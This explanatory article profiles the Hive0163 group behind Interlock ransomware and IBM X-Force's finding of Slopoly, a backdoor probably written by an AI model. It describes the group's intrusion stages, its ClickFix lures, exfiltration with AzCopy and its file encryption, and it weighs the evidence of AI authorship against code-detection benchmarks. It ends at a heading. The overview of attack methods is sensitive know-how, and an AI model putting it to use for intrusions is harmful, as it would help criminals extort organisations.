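# Hive0163, the ransomware group IBM X-Force linked to the Slopoly malware

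## Who Hive0163 is and how its extortion works

Hive0163 is the name that IBM's cybersecurity unit, X-Force, uses for the criminals who deploy Interlock ransomware. The group copies a victim's data, then uses the ransomware to encrypt the files so that nobody can open them without a key the group holds. It demands money both for the key and for keeping the copies private. The group has been active since September 2024, mainly against organisations in North America and Europe. The name Hive0163 became more widely known in March 2026 through X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks*, which describes an intrusion in which the group used Slopoly, a script that an AI model had probably written.

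### The name and where it comes from

IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) describes X-Force as a team of hackers, responders, researchers and analysts. The hackers break into clients' systems with permission, to find weak points before criminals do. The responders help organisations during and after attacks, and X-Force found Slopoly during one such job, on a server in the victim's network. The researchers and analysts study the findings and write the reports.

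Investigators seldom know at first who an attacker is. According to *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025), analysts usually record the victims, malicious programs, internet domains and server addresses in an intrusion, look for links among them, and label the resulting cluster of activity. The label may turn out to cover one gang, or several that share a tool. For example, analysts once attributed all intrusions involving the Winnti backdoor to a single "Winnti Group", but later found that several groups used it. Similarly, researchers first filed the early Interlock intrusions under the name Chaya_002, according to the *Threat Actor Profile* (2026) from Health-ISAC, a body through which health organisations share warnings. They later recognised Chaya_002 as a traffic distribution system, which sorts visitors to hacked websites and sends selected ones to a malicious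 page.

Hive0163 is one of IBM's numbered names for threat groups. Mühr and Fasulo, in *Hive0137 and AI-supplemented malware distribution*, write that X-Force tracks dozens of groups. The one they describe, Hive0137, distributes malware for others. Fortuna (2023), in *Threat actor naming conventions*, writes that IBM uses "Hive" for groups still under research and "ITG" (IBM Threat Group) for established ones. This is one blogger's account, but it fits IBM's use of ITG23 for the long-studied criminals behind the Trickbot malware and Conti ransomware.

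Other companies have their own names for what is probably the same group. Sophos' *Interlock ransomware gang creates volatile situation* calls it GOLD EMBRACE. The duplicate names persist because each security company sees mostly its own customers' networks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) cites this difference in visibility to explain why groups rarely match one to one across companies. To establish that two names refer to the same people, competitors would have to show each other confidential data. CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike, Microsoft aim to eliminate confusion in threat group attribution* reports that the two companies instead agreed to publish the links between their names while each keeps its own scheme.

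Published lists of aliases help, but they contain mistakes. Roa and colleagues collected 3,287 names and sorted them into 977 clusters of supposed aliases. Most clusters (62%) held only one name, and 2% held fifteen or more. The largest clusters included some false matches. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attackers and their methods, one organisation's definition of a group may overlap only partly with another's.

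### An attack from entry to demand

*#StopRansomware* (CISA, 2025), a joint advisory dated 22 July 2025, describes how Interlock attacks proceed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the FBI, the federal health department and a centre that shares threat information among state and local governments. It draws on FBI investigations up to June 2025 and on reports from private companies.

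The attackers first need to run a program on one computer inside the organisation, and they usually trick a user into running it. In one method, they hack a legitimate website so that it offers visitors a fake browser update. The FBI considers this an unusual way for a ransomware group to gain access. In another, ClickFix, a fake verification page asks visitors to prove that they are human by pressing a few keys. The keystrokes paste and run a malicious command that the page has already placed on the clipboard. ClickFix doesn't need a software flaw, because the user has permission to run commands.

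Hive0163 does not always break into networks itself. It reportedly relies on initial access brokers, criminals who break into networks and pass the access to others, often for money. IBM X-Force lists two: TA569, which spreads SocGholish malware, and TAG-124, which runs a traffic distribution system. This complicates investigations because the intruder and the person who sends the ransom demand may work for different gangs.

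A command that runs once gives the attackers only brief access, so they install a backdoor, a program that lets them control the computer remotely. The backdoor contacts the attackers' command-and-control (C2) server, collects orders, carries them out and sends back the results. According to CISA, the group sets its backdoor to restart whenever the user logs in, in some cases under the name "Chrome Updater". Slopoly is a backdoor, but the ones IBM most often associates with Hive0163 are NodeSnake, which mainly fetches further malware, and the more capable InterlockRAT.

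Security software looks for malware it recognises, so the attackers disguise theirs with a crypter. This tool encrypts or compresses the malware and packs it inside a second program, the loader, which unpacks and starts it on the victim's machine. Defenders learn to spot each disguise, so the crypter's developers have to keep changing it. IBM X-Force's *Interlock and Rhysida within the ransomware ecosystem* explains that this makes a good crypting provider valuable to criminals, and that advanced groups often rely on exclusive crypters. A private crypter is therefore a strong sign that the malware's distributor has dealings with the crypter's developer.

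Once the backdoor is in place, the attackers use Windows' own utilities to list the computer's settings, drives and running services, and the machines it has been in contact with. This can reveal what security tools they face. They install programs that collect saved passwords and record keystrokes, then use the stolen credentials to log in to other machines through the kinds of remote-access software that IT departments use. CISA reports that they have taken over domain administrator accounts, which control users and computers across an organisation's Windows network.

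Next they copy data out, before encrypting anything. The FBI has seen them browse victims' cloud storage with Microsoft's storage program and send files away with ordinary transfer tools. Encryption halts work and alerts the victim, whereas a large file transfer can go unnoticed.

The Windows version of Interlock combines two encryption methods, according to IBM X-Force's analysis. It creates a new key for each file and uses it to encrypt the file with AES, a cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. It then encrypts that key with RSA, which lets anyone encrypt with a public key but requires the matching private key to decrypt. By default, it attaches the encrypted key to the file. The attackers hold the private key, so victims cannot decrypt the attached keys to recover their files. Interlock skips the main Windows folders and many program files, presumably so that the computer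 still works well enough to display a ransom note.

As of July 2025, the authorities had seen the group encrypt only virtual machines, simulated computers that many organisations run by the dozen on a single physical server. CISA warned that the group might also attack physical machines.

The ransom note gives the victim a unique code and the address of a site on Tor, a network that hides where a site's operators are. The attackers state the sum they want, in Bitcoin, only after the victim makes contact. They threaten to publish the stolen data on their leak site, the "Worldwide Secrets Blog", if the victim does not pay. CISA notes that they have carried out this threat before.

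### Why backups do not remove the threat

Security specialists call this combination double extortion. A good backup is close to a complete defence against encryption alone, because the victim can clean its machines, restore the files and ignore the ransom note. But a hospital that restores every system within a day still faces the publication of its patients' records, because the attackers still have a copy.

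A ransom payment can buy a decryption key and a promise to delete the stolen data. The victim can test the key on a few files but has no comparable way to check that the attackers have deleted every copy of the data, so they could make the same threat again after being paid. The promise is worth paying for only if the victim believes the group will otherwise publish the data, so the group's income depends partly on its record of publishing.

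Backups can also fail. In March 2026, Sophos investigated an Interlock intrusion in which the customer's IT staff at first believed they had backups to restore from, but were wrong. The organisation also lacked up-to-date network documentation and a full equipment inventory, so it was hard to establish what the virtual machines should have contained. It never regained access to its virtual environment and had to rebuild it. The attackers had also taken data, so the customer faced a possible leak as well as the loss of its systems.

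### A closed group

Many ransomware operations run as ransomware-as-a-service. Developers write the ransomware and lend it to outside attackers, called affiliates, who break into networks and hand over a share of the proceeds. IBM X-Force says that Rhysida, an operation with possible ties to Interlock, has worked this way since at least May 2023. The name of the ransomware therefore does not show who carried out an attack. For example, Microsoft uses the name Vanilla Tempest for one group of attackers that deploys Rhysida and has also deployed a different ransomware called INC.

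Interlock seems to be organised differently from Rhysida. IBM X-Force writes that the group "does not appear to operate" as a service. Sophos describes what looks like a small, dedicated team that develops its own malware and conducts its own attacks, and Arctic Wolf's *Threat Actor Profile* adds that the group has no affiliates and does not advertise. If this is right, finding Interlock on a victim's network is much better evidence of who carried out the attack than finding Rhysida would be.

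The agreement among these companies is some evidence that the group is closed, but it rests partly on a lack of advertising. A gang that lent its tools privately to two or three trusted partners would not need to advertise, and from outside it could look much like a closed team. IBM X-Force reports a detail that leaves some room for this. When NodeSnake first contacts its C2 server, it sends a "vendor ID", which IBM thinks might distinguish between affiliates. IBM has found only two values so far, and they concern the backdoor, so they do not show that anyone outside the group can use the ransomware. Even if the group is closed, it does not appear self-sufficient, because it reportedly gets access from brokers.

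### What IBM has published

IBM published its first report on Hive0163 on 12 March 2026, according to *Hive0163*, an entry in the public malware catalogue Malpedia. In the report, IBM malware analyst Golo Mühr describes the intrusion of early 2026, examines Slopoly and the Interlock ransomware, and argues that AI is cutting the time criminals need to develop malware. The second publication, the much broader study of Interlock and Rhysida, draws on more than two years of observations to trace which malware, crypters and access brokers the two operations use. It also describes tools from servers that Hive0163 probably ran.

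The second study appeared by mid-June 2026. It discusses events of May, and Securitricks, a site that indexes security reports, lists it under 12 June. IBM may have released it slightly earlier, because Securitricks listed the Slopoly report five days after publication. SOC Prime published a summary of the study, *Interlock and Rhysida* (2026), on 16 June.

The two publications define the group slightly differently. In March, IBM X-Force called Hive0163 a "cluster" of financially motivated actors who deploy Interlock. It described several shifting subclusters with access to private crypters, backdoors and ransomware variants, and warned that intrusions with the group's backdoors might not always end in Interlock. In the later study, IBM X-Force treats Hive0163 and the Interlock ransomware group as the same thing. For most purposes they are, but if a subcluster deployed some other ransomware,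 the attack would fit the March description of Hive0163 without being an Interlock attack.

IBM is the main source for much of what follows. It also sells threat intelligence, so it benefits when a threat looks new and serious, and its March report ends by offering a trial of a paid intelligence service. Press coverage, such as The Hacker News's article on Slopoly, relies on IBM's account and does not independently confirm it. However, the US agencies and Sophos investigated Interlock attacks themselves, and their findings support IBM's general picture of how the group works.

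### Timeline

The early dates below come mainly from government and industry profiles, and the latest comes from RansomLook's *Interlock*, a page that tracks posts on the group's leak site. Forescout, a security company that studied Interlock's first year, says the group began as an unknown actor of medium sophistication with a basic backdoor for stealing credentials. By January 2025, the group had a family of backdoors in several programming languages.

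- **September 2024:** Investigators first observe Interlock ransomware, late in the month.
- **October 2024:** The name Interlock comes to light, and researchers begin to suspect an organised team.
- **February 2025:** The group starts to disguise its malware as remote-connection software such as FortiClient and Cisco AnyConnect.
- **22 July 2025:** CISA, the FBI and their partners publish their joint advisory.
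- **Early 2026:** IBM X-Force finds Slopoly during an Interlock intrusion.
- **12 March 2026:** IBM publishes its report on Slopoly.
- **By 12 June 2026:** IBM publishes its study of Interlock and Rhysida.
- **10 August 2026:** Health-ISAC lists the group as active.
- **31 August 2026:** RansomLook records a new post on the leak site.

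## What investigators found inside the group's intrusions

The attack in which IBM found Slopoly began when someone at the victim organisation followed the instructions on a fake verification page. IBM X-Force lists the tools the attackers used and roughly in what order, but does not name the organisation, its industry or its country, or say how long the attackers spent inside in total. Comparing this case with other investigators' accounts of Interlock intrusions from 2024 and 2025 helps to separate the group's habits from one-off choices.

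### The early-2026 intrusion, stage by stage

The command that the user pasted started PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows, and installed NodeSnake. This backdoor runs on Node.js, a legitimate program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It gave the attackers access that could survive a restart. NodeSnake can fetch more malware, run a single command and return the result, or update itself. Exploring a network this way is slow, because the attackers have to wait for NodeSnake to check in for each command.

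The next tool, InterlockRAT, removed most of that delay. It keeps a two-way connection to the C2 server open and can use it to give the attackers a reverse shell, a live command prompt on the infected computer. The shell is called "reverse" because the infected computer connects out to the attackers, and firewalls usually allow outgoing connections more readily than incoming ones. InterlockRAT can also relay the attackers' traffic to other machines in the organisation, so that it appears to come from the infected computer.

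IBM X-Force's later study describes how the group uses this access, without referring to a specific victim. The attackers survey the organisation's Windows network, then move between machines mainly with Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for operating another computer remotely. They start these sessions through InterlockRAT's reverse shell, so the logins look local and would not trigger an alarm set only for Remote Desktop connections from the internet.

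Both backdoors contained a list of addresses at a tunnelling service run by Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many legitimate websites. The tunnel hides the location of the attackers' server behind Cloudflare's network. Both backdoors also contained a shorter list of direct server addresses. If defenders block one address, the backdoor can try the others.

The attackers used the backdoor to bring in Slopoly and at least two legitimate tools, Advanced IP Scanner and AzCopy. Advanced IP Scanner finds the computers on a network, which helps an intruder choose what to steal or encrypt. AzCopy is Microsoft's program for moving large amounts of data to and from its Azure cloud storage, and an intruder can use it to copy stolen data to an account they control. IBM also found the Interlock ransomware, packed inside a loader called JunkFiction.

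Slopoly seems to have added little to what the attackers already had. It gave them another connection to one server for sending commands and receiving the results. InterlockRAT already let them do both. IBM cites the other backdoors and Slopoly's late arrival as signs that the group was testing a new tool in a real attack, as in a "live-fire exercise".

Another possible explanation is that the group wanted a spare backdoor in case defenders found the first, as attackers often do. In a Rhysida-type infection described in IBM X-Force's later study, the operators added a second copy of one backdoor, with different C2 servers, five days after the first. The group may have wanted both a test and a spare. The timing alone is not enough to tell which mattered more, and the commands that might have shown it are missing.

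### ClickFix from the user's side

GuidePoint Security's *Interlock Intrusion* describes how one employee encountered this kind of trap, in a case that IBM dates to January 2025. The employee searched for a legitimate website during a workday and opened it. Attackers had hacked the site, which probably showed a pop-up with an "I'm not a robot" button. Clicking the button started a script that probably copied text to the clipboard and displayed the keys to press.

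The first keys, Windows and R, open the Run box, a small window for starting programs by name. The user then pastes in text and presses Enter. People often complete genuine verification checks, and here there is no attachment or obvious download to make them suspicious. Someone who has never used the Run box may not realise that text pasted there can start a program.

IBM X-Force recommends that organisations disable the Windows+R shortcut or monitor the part of the Windows registry that records recent entries in the Run box. Disabling the shortcut can stop the attack before anything runs, with little inconvenience to staff who never use it. Monitoring keeps the shortcut available but produces an alert only after the command has started, so somebody has to respond quickly. Both measures concern the Run box, but IBM notes that ClickFix uses "various methods" to manipulate people, and a page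 that sent users to a different window would avoid both.

This is one reason for IBM's broader advice to look for suspicious behaviour and rely less on recognising particular malware. In GuidePoint's case, for example, PowerShell downloaded Node.js into an employee's personal folder and started it. That would be unusual on an accountant's computer, however well the attackers had disguised the backdoor.

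A July 2025 advisory from CISA and its partners also recommends user training, limits on command-line tools and filtering of internet addresses. Address filtering will probably have mixed results. It can block a known malicious server from which the pasted command downloads software, but users often start at a legitimate site that nobody has yet reported as hacked.

### Why victims cannot unlock the files

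Interlock encrypts each file's AES key with RSA, so a victim would need the criminals' private RSA key to decrypt the files. Even the shortest AES keys have 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so a machine trying a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Working out the private RSA key from the public one would mean finding the two large prime numbers whose product forms part of the public key, and no publicly known method can do this for keys of the size in ordinary use.

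The ransomware's developers use AES to encrypt files because it is fast enough for large ones. Anyone who has an AES key can decrypt with it, so the developers encrypt the keys with RSA, whose decryption key only the criminals hold. RSA is slow and suits only small pieces of data, such as these keys. Each file has its own AES key, which has to exist briefly in the computer's memory. An investigator who captured one there could open only that file.

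Victims of other ransomware have sometimes recovered their files because its developers made a mistake, such as generating predictable keys. Neither IBM X-Force nor Talos, the research arm of the networking company Cisco, reports such a mistake in Interlock. Both found that it uses a public encryption library, which is safer for the criminals than writing their own. The developers evidently kept working on the program, since the version Talos examined in 2024 used LibTomCrypt, while the one in IBM's 2026 case used OpenSSL with a newer mode of AES that also detects changes to the encrypted data.

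IBM found a new option in the ransomware that stores the encrypted keys in a separate folder instead of attaching them to the files. Victims who delete that folder during clean-up may destroy the only copies of the keys, and then even the criminals' private key could not restore the files.

Interlock can also encrypt files that are in use, such as those of a running database. It uses a Windows component to identify the program that has the file open, and stops that program if necessary. It encrypts the system drive last.

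IBM and Talos both found that Interlock can create a scheduled task that runs it daily at 8 p.m. with the highest Windows privileges. Talos interpreted the task as a way for the ransomware to keep running on the machine, but IBM found that Interlock starts the task immediately and then deletes it. The task's purpose, at least in the newer version, is therefore probably to gain those privileges.

### What IBM could not recover

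IBM X-Force recovered the Slopoly script and inferred that a program called a builder had generated it, because the script contained a timestamp and settings of the kind a builder fills in. IBM did not recover the builder, so it could not see what other versions the group could produce.

Slopoly's role is hard to judge because IBM could not recover any of the commands the attackers ran on the infected server while the malware was active. The script polls its C2 server for a new command every 50 seconds, or about 12,000 times in a week, so the attackers could have had a command carried out within a minute at almost any point that week. They may have run their whole data theft through Slopoly, or typed a few test commands and gone back to InterlockRAT.

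Records of the commands could have survived in the detailed log Slopoly keeps on the infected machine, or on the C2 server. IBM does not report finding any commands in the log, and it shows only the server's login page, in an image it credits to a user of the social network X.

Several accounts go further than this evidence. BleepingComputer, a security news site, opened its story by saying that Slopoly had allowed an attacker to stay on a server for more than a week "and steal data", as reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *AI-generated Slopoly malware used in Interlock ransomware attack*. SC Media's *AI-generated malware Slopoly used in Interlock ransomware attacks*, which credits BleepingComputer, changed this to "facilitating significant data exfiltration". IBM's report gives no figure for the data taken in this attack, so it does not support the word "significant".

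The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a public list of harmful events involving AI, makes a similar claim in *AI-Generated Slopoly Malware Used in Hive0163 Ransomware Attacks*, which says Slopoly enabled "persistent unauthorized access and data theft". There is good evidence that Slopoly enabled the access, but not that it enabled the theft. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view. It classes the case as an "AI incident", meaning that the use of an AI system directly led to harm, and lists data theft among the harms. The unauthorised access might be enough to justify that label, but the theft can't yet be counted towards it.

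*AI-assisted Slopoly malware powers Hive0163's ransomware campaigns* (Paganini, 2026) makes a different addition, listing Slopoly among the tools the attackers used to spread through the network. IBM places Slopoly on one server and does not describe it as a means of reaching others. The Hacker News (2026) was more careful and reported that the nature of the commands was unknown.

Slopoly could have helped with the theft, since it runs any command it receives, including one to start AzCopy. But IBM reports that the attackers used their existing backdoor to bring in both AzCopy and Slopoly, so they already had a way to steal data without the new script. Based on what IBM recovered, the attack would quite possibly have gone much the same way without Slopoly.

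### Earlier intrusions

In a case Talos published in November 2024, a user visited a hacked news website that offered a fake Chrome update. The file came from a retailer's website, which had also been hacked. When the user opened the file, it downloaded the genuine Chrome installer, presumably to avoid suspicion, and set up a backdoor that started at every login.

The attackers then collected saved passwords and keystrokes. Talos thinks, with moderate confidence, that they obtained more powerful accounts by Kerberoasting, in which an intruder uses an ordinary account to request login tickets for service accounts. The intruder then tries to work out the passwords from the tickets on another computer, where wrong guesses don't trigger alerts.

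The attackers moved between machines with Remote Desktop, used Microsoft's storage software to look for sensitive files, and uploaded data to their own Azure account with AzCopy. On some servers, Talos found that the endpoint detection and response software, which watches for suspicious behaviour on each computer, was no longer working. About 17 days after the first infection, the attackers launched the Interlock ransomware. Their ransom note gave the victim 96 hours to respond before they would publish the data and alert the media.

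GuidePoint's case from January 2025 went through similar stages but involved more visible damage. After the fake verification page, the attackers installed Node.js malware, which IBM thinks was NodeSnake, and a remote-control program. They scanned the network and took over an administrator account, after which GuidePoint observed no activity for a week. When the attackers returned, they hijacked an employee's open Microsoft 365 session and obtained an administrator's credentials in the password manager LastPass, a type of login that can open many services at once.

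The intruders copied data out with AzCopy, switched off Microsoft's antivirus software and distributed the Interlock ransomware across the network. The organisation first noticed the attack when staff lost access to their Microsoft 365 accounts after the intruders reset passwords in bulk. The ransom note set a 72-hour deadline and listed privacy laws that the victim might have broken, including the EU's GDPR and the US health-privacy law HIPAA.

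*Interlock Ransomware* (Deveraturda, Betts and colleagues, 2026), published by Fortinet, another security company, on 29 January 2026, describes a much longer intrusion. Fortinet summarizes it as a "multi-month" intrusion in FortiGuard Labs' *Campaign Targeting Enterprise Firewalls* (2026). It is probably the Fortinet case that IBM dates to March 2025, in which a likely ClickFix infection led to NodeSnake and then to Supper, a backdoor closely related to InterlockRAT.

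The US advisory covers more victims than any of these accounts, but it shouldn't be counted as a separate confirmation when it agrees with Talos. Talos contributed to it, and seven of its seventeen notes cite Talos's article, including for the passages on Remote Desktop, Kerberoasting and AzCopy. The FBI's own observations are clearest on how the attackers get in and how their backdoors survive a restart. Even there, some of the evidence may come from the victim in Talos's case, because the files the FBI collected include a fake updater with the same distinctive name as the one in that case.

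GuidePoint's case may also conflict with the advisory's statement that the group had encrypted only virtual machines. GuidePoint reports that six months earlier, the attackers copied Interlock to devices across the network, causing widespread encryption. It does not specify how many of those devices were virtual, so the two accounts may be compatible. But the Windows version of Interlock searches whatever drives it finds, so an organisation would be unwise to treat its physical machines as safe.

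### Which habits recur

Three cases are detailed enough to compare directly.

| Investigator | How the attackers got in | Tool for copying data | Known time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos, 2024 | Fake Chrome update | AzCopy | About 17 days |
| GuidePoint Security, January 2025 | Fake verification page | AzCopy | More than a week |
| IBM X-Force, early 2026 | ClickFix | AzCopy (found, use not described) | More than a week on one server |

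The use of AzCopy is the most distinctive habit the intrusions share. GuidePoint called this use "somewhat uncommon" among ransomware groups, and IBM later found a copy of the tool on a server that Hive0163 probably ran. Remote Desktop and network scanners are much less useful for identifying the group because many attackers use them. Cloudflare tunnels also recur. GuidePoint found six tunnel addresses in malware from the intrusion it investigated, and Forescout traces the practice back to the earliest confirmed Interlock incidents.

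File names don't reliably identify the attackers' tools. In the intrusion Talos investigated, the attackers gave the ransomware the name of a standard Windows component, and in the one GuidePoint investigated, they gave the same name to AzCopy.

Forescout puts the group's average time inside a network at 15 to 24 days, which fits Talos's case but not Fortinet's. A defender might reasonably expect a couple of weeks between the first infection and the encryption, but an intruder who has been present for months may still deploy ransomware.

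These cases are a small and uneven sample. IBM counted around 80 victims claimed on Interlock's leak site in 2025, but its later study cites only three Interlock-related infections from that year that other companies had described. An intrusion gets a published account only if somebody investigates it, enough evidence survives, and the investigators think the case is worth publishing. Unusual techniques are therefore probably overrepresented. Attacks that defenders stop early may be missing altogether, because they are harder to connect to the group without the ransomware.

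The sample is least reliable as a guide to how the group gets in, because its methods have changed several times. In many cases, ClickFix replaced the fake browser updates of 2024. IBM linked a set of fake Microsoft Teams installers to the group in December 2025, and Sophos reports that the group has more recently exploited a flaw in Cisco's firewall management software. Training staff to recognise ClickFix's fake verification pages is useful, but it doesn't protect against the Cisco exploit, which doesn't depend on a user making a mistake.

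The group has behaved more consistently after entry. In each of the three cases in the table, the attackers needed to reach other machines and had brought a tool for moving data in bulk. CISA's advice to segment networks and require multifactor authentication makes it harder to reach other machines. To detect bulk transfers, an organisation that never uses AzCopy can treat its appearance as an alarm, but one that uses it every day has to check which storage account the data is going to.

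## The Slopoly script and the signs that an AI model wrote it

IBM X-Force thinks a large language model (LLM), an AI model that generates text and program code, likely wrote Slopoly. It bases this on how the code looks, and does not report finding any record of a person asking a model for the script. IBM uploaded a redacted copy to VirusTotal, a service that scans and shares suspicious files, so other analysts can check much of the evidence.

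### What the script does

Slopoly first collects the infected computer's name and public IP address, the current user's name, and whether the script has administrator rights. It sends these to its C2 server every 30 seconds in a message called a heartbeat, which lets the operators see which infected machines they can still reach. Every 50 seconds, Slopoly also checks the server for a command, runs any it finds through the Windows command prompt, and sends back the result.

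The script stays in place through a scheduled task called "Runtime Broker", which is also the name of a genuine Windows process. IBM found no advanced techniques in the script, but Agnes Ramos-Beauchamp, a malware analyst at IBM, told IT Brew that even a simple PowerShell backdoor can let an attacker download more malware, steal data and move to other computers.

Over seven uninterrupted days, the script would send 20,160 heartbeats and 12,096 requests for orders. The two timers line up every 150 seconds, so a pattern of five heartbeats and three requests would repeat about 4,000 times. Network delays would vary the timing slightly, but people don't use the internet this regularly, and monitoring software can look for the pattern. Some legitimate programs also contact their servers on a timer, for example to check for updates, so defenders need a second sign, such as a destination nobody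 in the organisation recognises.

Many backdoors avoid this kind of detection by varying their timing at random, a technique known as jitter. Slopoly contains a function named Jitter but never uses it.

### IBM's clues

The unused function is one of six features that IBM cites as signs that an LLM wrote the script. Most of the others reflect tidy programming, which is less common in malware than in other software.

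The script has extensive comments, which explain the code to human readers and don't affect how it runs. Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, also considers comments a telltale sign of AI authorship. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, she describes suspected AI-written scripts with a comment for each function, often in the same format and sometimes with emojis. She thinks a malware author would not do this. Criminals have good reason to leave comments out, because comments help investigators. But Hive0163 seems to develop its malware as a team, which would give its programmers a reason to write comments for each other. A programmer could also have copied the code, comments included, from a public project.

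Slopoly has code for handling errors, and it keeps a detailed log. LLMs often add both even when the user doesn't ask for them. However, any backdoor that has to run unattended for days needs some error handling. The log is odder because it leaves a record on the victim's machine, but it would help developers try out a new tool, which IBM thinks Hive0163 was doing. If IBM is right, the trial explains the log, which then adds little to the case that an AI model wrote Slopoly.

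The script's variables (labels for stored values) have accurate names. Hurried programmers often choose short or vague names, and malware authors sometimes scramble them. But clear names are ordinary good practice, and programmers' habits vary. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) lists naming conventions and commenting style among the features researchers use to work out who or what wrote a piece of code.

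IBM suggests that the Jitter function may be left over from repeated revisions with an LLM. For example, a user might ask for random timing, then request another change and receive a version that never calls the function. People also leave unused code in programs when they change their minds or run out of time. The developers may have copied the function from another backdoor, or planned to enable it in some versions.

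IBM's remaining clue is that the script's comments describe it as a "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client", which IBM calls "another strong indicator". Polymorphic malware changes its own code to avoid detection, and Slopoly cannot do this while it runs. IBM says that AI-generated software tends to be labelled as more advanced than it is, and a programmer who knew the term would be less likely to misuse it. Still, IBM notes that Slopoly's builder may give each copy different settings and function names. A developer could loosely call that polymorphic, and criminals also exaggerate what their tools can do.

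A case from June 2026 had stronger clues. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company Huntress into an intruder who used a PowerShell script to map a Windows network. The script was titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED" and had a placeholder for a server name, several fallback methods and excessively colourful screen output. The title reads like a chatbot's reply to someone who has complained that earlier versions failed, and a tidy programmer would have little reason to write it. The placeholder is weaker evidence. Kaye has long seen placeholder names in malware containing example code copied from the internet, so this one suggests that the intruder didn't write the code, but not that an LLM did.

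### How the clues combine

An analyst can combine clues like these with Bayes' rule. The analyst estimates the odds that an LLM wrote the script before looking at the code, then multiplies those odds by a ratio for each clue. The ratio is how often the clue appears in LLM-written scripts divided by how often it appears in human-written ones. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose LLMs write one in five new malicious scripts, so the starting odds that an LLM wrote a given script are 1 to 4. Suppose also that extensive comments, logging, error handling and accurate names each appear in 80% of LLM-written scripts and 20% of human-written ones. Each clue then multiplies the odds by 4. If the clues were independent, all four together would multiply the odds by 256, bringing them to 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98%.

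But the clues are probably not independent, because a programmer who writes careful comments is also more likely to handle errors and choose clear names. In the extreme case, every author leaves either all four clues or none, so an analyst who has seen the comments would learn nothing more from the other three. The odds that an AI model wrote the script would then rise only from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%.

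The truth probably lies in between, so the table includes a middle case in which each of the other three clues multiplies the odds by 1.25 once the comments are counted. The last column adds the "polymorphic" comment, assuming it is five times as common in LLM-written scripts and unrelated to tidiness.

| Overlap among the four tidiness clues | Probability from those clues (invented) | With the "polymorphic" comment (invented) |
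|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99.7% |
| Partial | 66% | 91% |
| Complete | 50% | 83% |

The starting odds matter too. If LLMs wrote only one in twenty new malicious scripts, the bottom-right figure would fall from 83% to 51%.

Figures for the starting odds, meaning the share of new scripts in real attacks that LLMs wrote, are hard to find. McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, examined 405 malware samples linked to AI, including some that merely impersonated AI brands. Only 12 had appeared on computers running security software from her employer, Palo Alto Networks. Arctic Wolf counted more than 22,000 files that triggered its AI-focused detection rules between February 2025 and February 2026. Neither source gives the share, because McBroom examined only samples linked to AI and Arctic Wolf's count has no total to compare it with. Arctic Wolf does describe AI-assisted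 development as a common part of attackers' toolkit, so the share was probably not tiny by early 2026.

IBM's "likely" is a reasonable summary of this evidence. The Hacker News was similarly cautious, describing "suspected" AI-generated malware. IBM is less consistent, because its introduction also refers to "AI-generated malware such as Slopoly" without qualification.

### How well software recognises LLM-written code

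Researchers have built detectors for LLM-written code, and their tests measure some of IBM's clues. In the SemEval-2026 Task 13 competition, teams trained detectors on 500,000 labelled code samples in Python, Java and C++. The organisers then tested the detectors on code that included other languages and other kinds of program.

Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, started with about 30 features of the code and kept the two that worked best, the proportion of lines that are comments and the proportion of words in the comments that are verbs. This supports IBM's emphasis on comments. A measure of how often names contain verbs helped much less, though it does not test whether names are accurate.

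Their final system scored 0.67 on macro-F1, which averages a detector's performance on human-written and LLM-written code. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5. Comments are therefore useful for detecting LLM-written code across many samples, but they are weak evidence for a firm conclusion about a single script.

Yotkova and colleagues also flagged any sample in which more than 30% of the lines looked like ordinary prose. In the training data, this rule matched about 10% of LLM-written samples and 0.1% of human-written ones, so in a calculation like the one above, a match would multiply the odds that an LLM wrote the sample by about 100. Stray chatbot text in Slopoly would be evidence of this kind, but IBM does not report any.

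Other teams did better in the competition. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) reports a score of 0.845, down from 0.993 on the validation data. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, came tenth of 81 entries with 0.698. One large pretrained model that Yotkova and colleagues tried dropped much more steeply on unfamiliar code, from 0.98 in validation to 0.25 on a test sample, which is worse than guessing.

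In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) investigated what causes such drops. They assembled two million pieces of code from human programmers and 77 AI models. For the basic test of telling human code from machine code, they trained detectors on solutions to algorithm problems in three languages.

| Code in the test | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Familiar kind of program, familiar language | 0.63 |
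| Familiar kind of program, new language | 0.42 |
| New kind of program, familiar language | 0.20 |
| New kind of program, new language | 0.21 |

Detection scores fell more when the kind of program was new than when the language was new. Programmers follow different conventions in different fields. Research code, for example, often has long explanatory comments whether a person or an AI model wrote it. Slopoly differs from the benchmark's code in both respects, because it is a backdoor and is written in PowerShell, which is not among the benchmark's nine languages. The scores don't measure how well a malware analyst would do. IBM's analysts know what human-written backdoors usually look like, which gives them an advantage over a detector trained on algorithm problems.

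All the detectors wrongly flagged some of the same human-written code as LLM-written, but they never all missed the same LLM-written piece. Orel and colleagues found no verbose comments or other typical LLM traits in the wrongly flagged code, and concluded that it simply differed from the human code in the training data. The same mistake is possible with Slopoly if its author was a person with coding habits unusual for a criminal.

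#### Unfamiliar models and edited code

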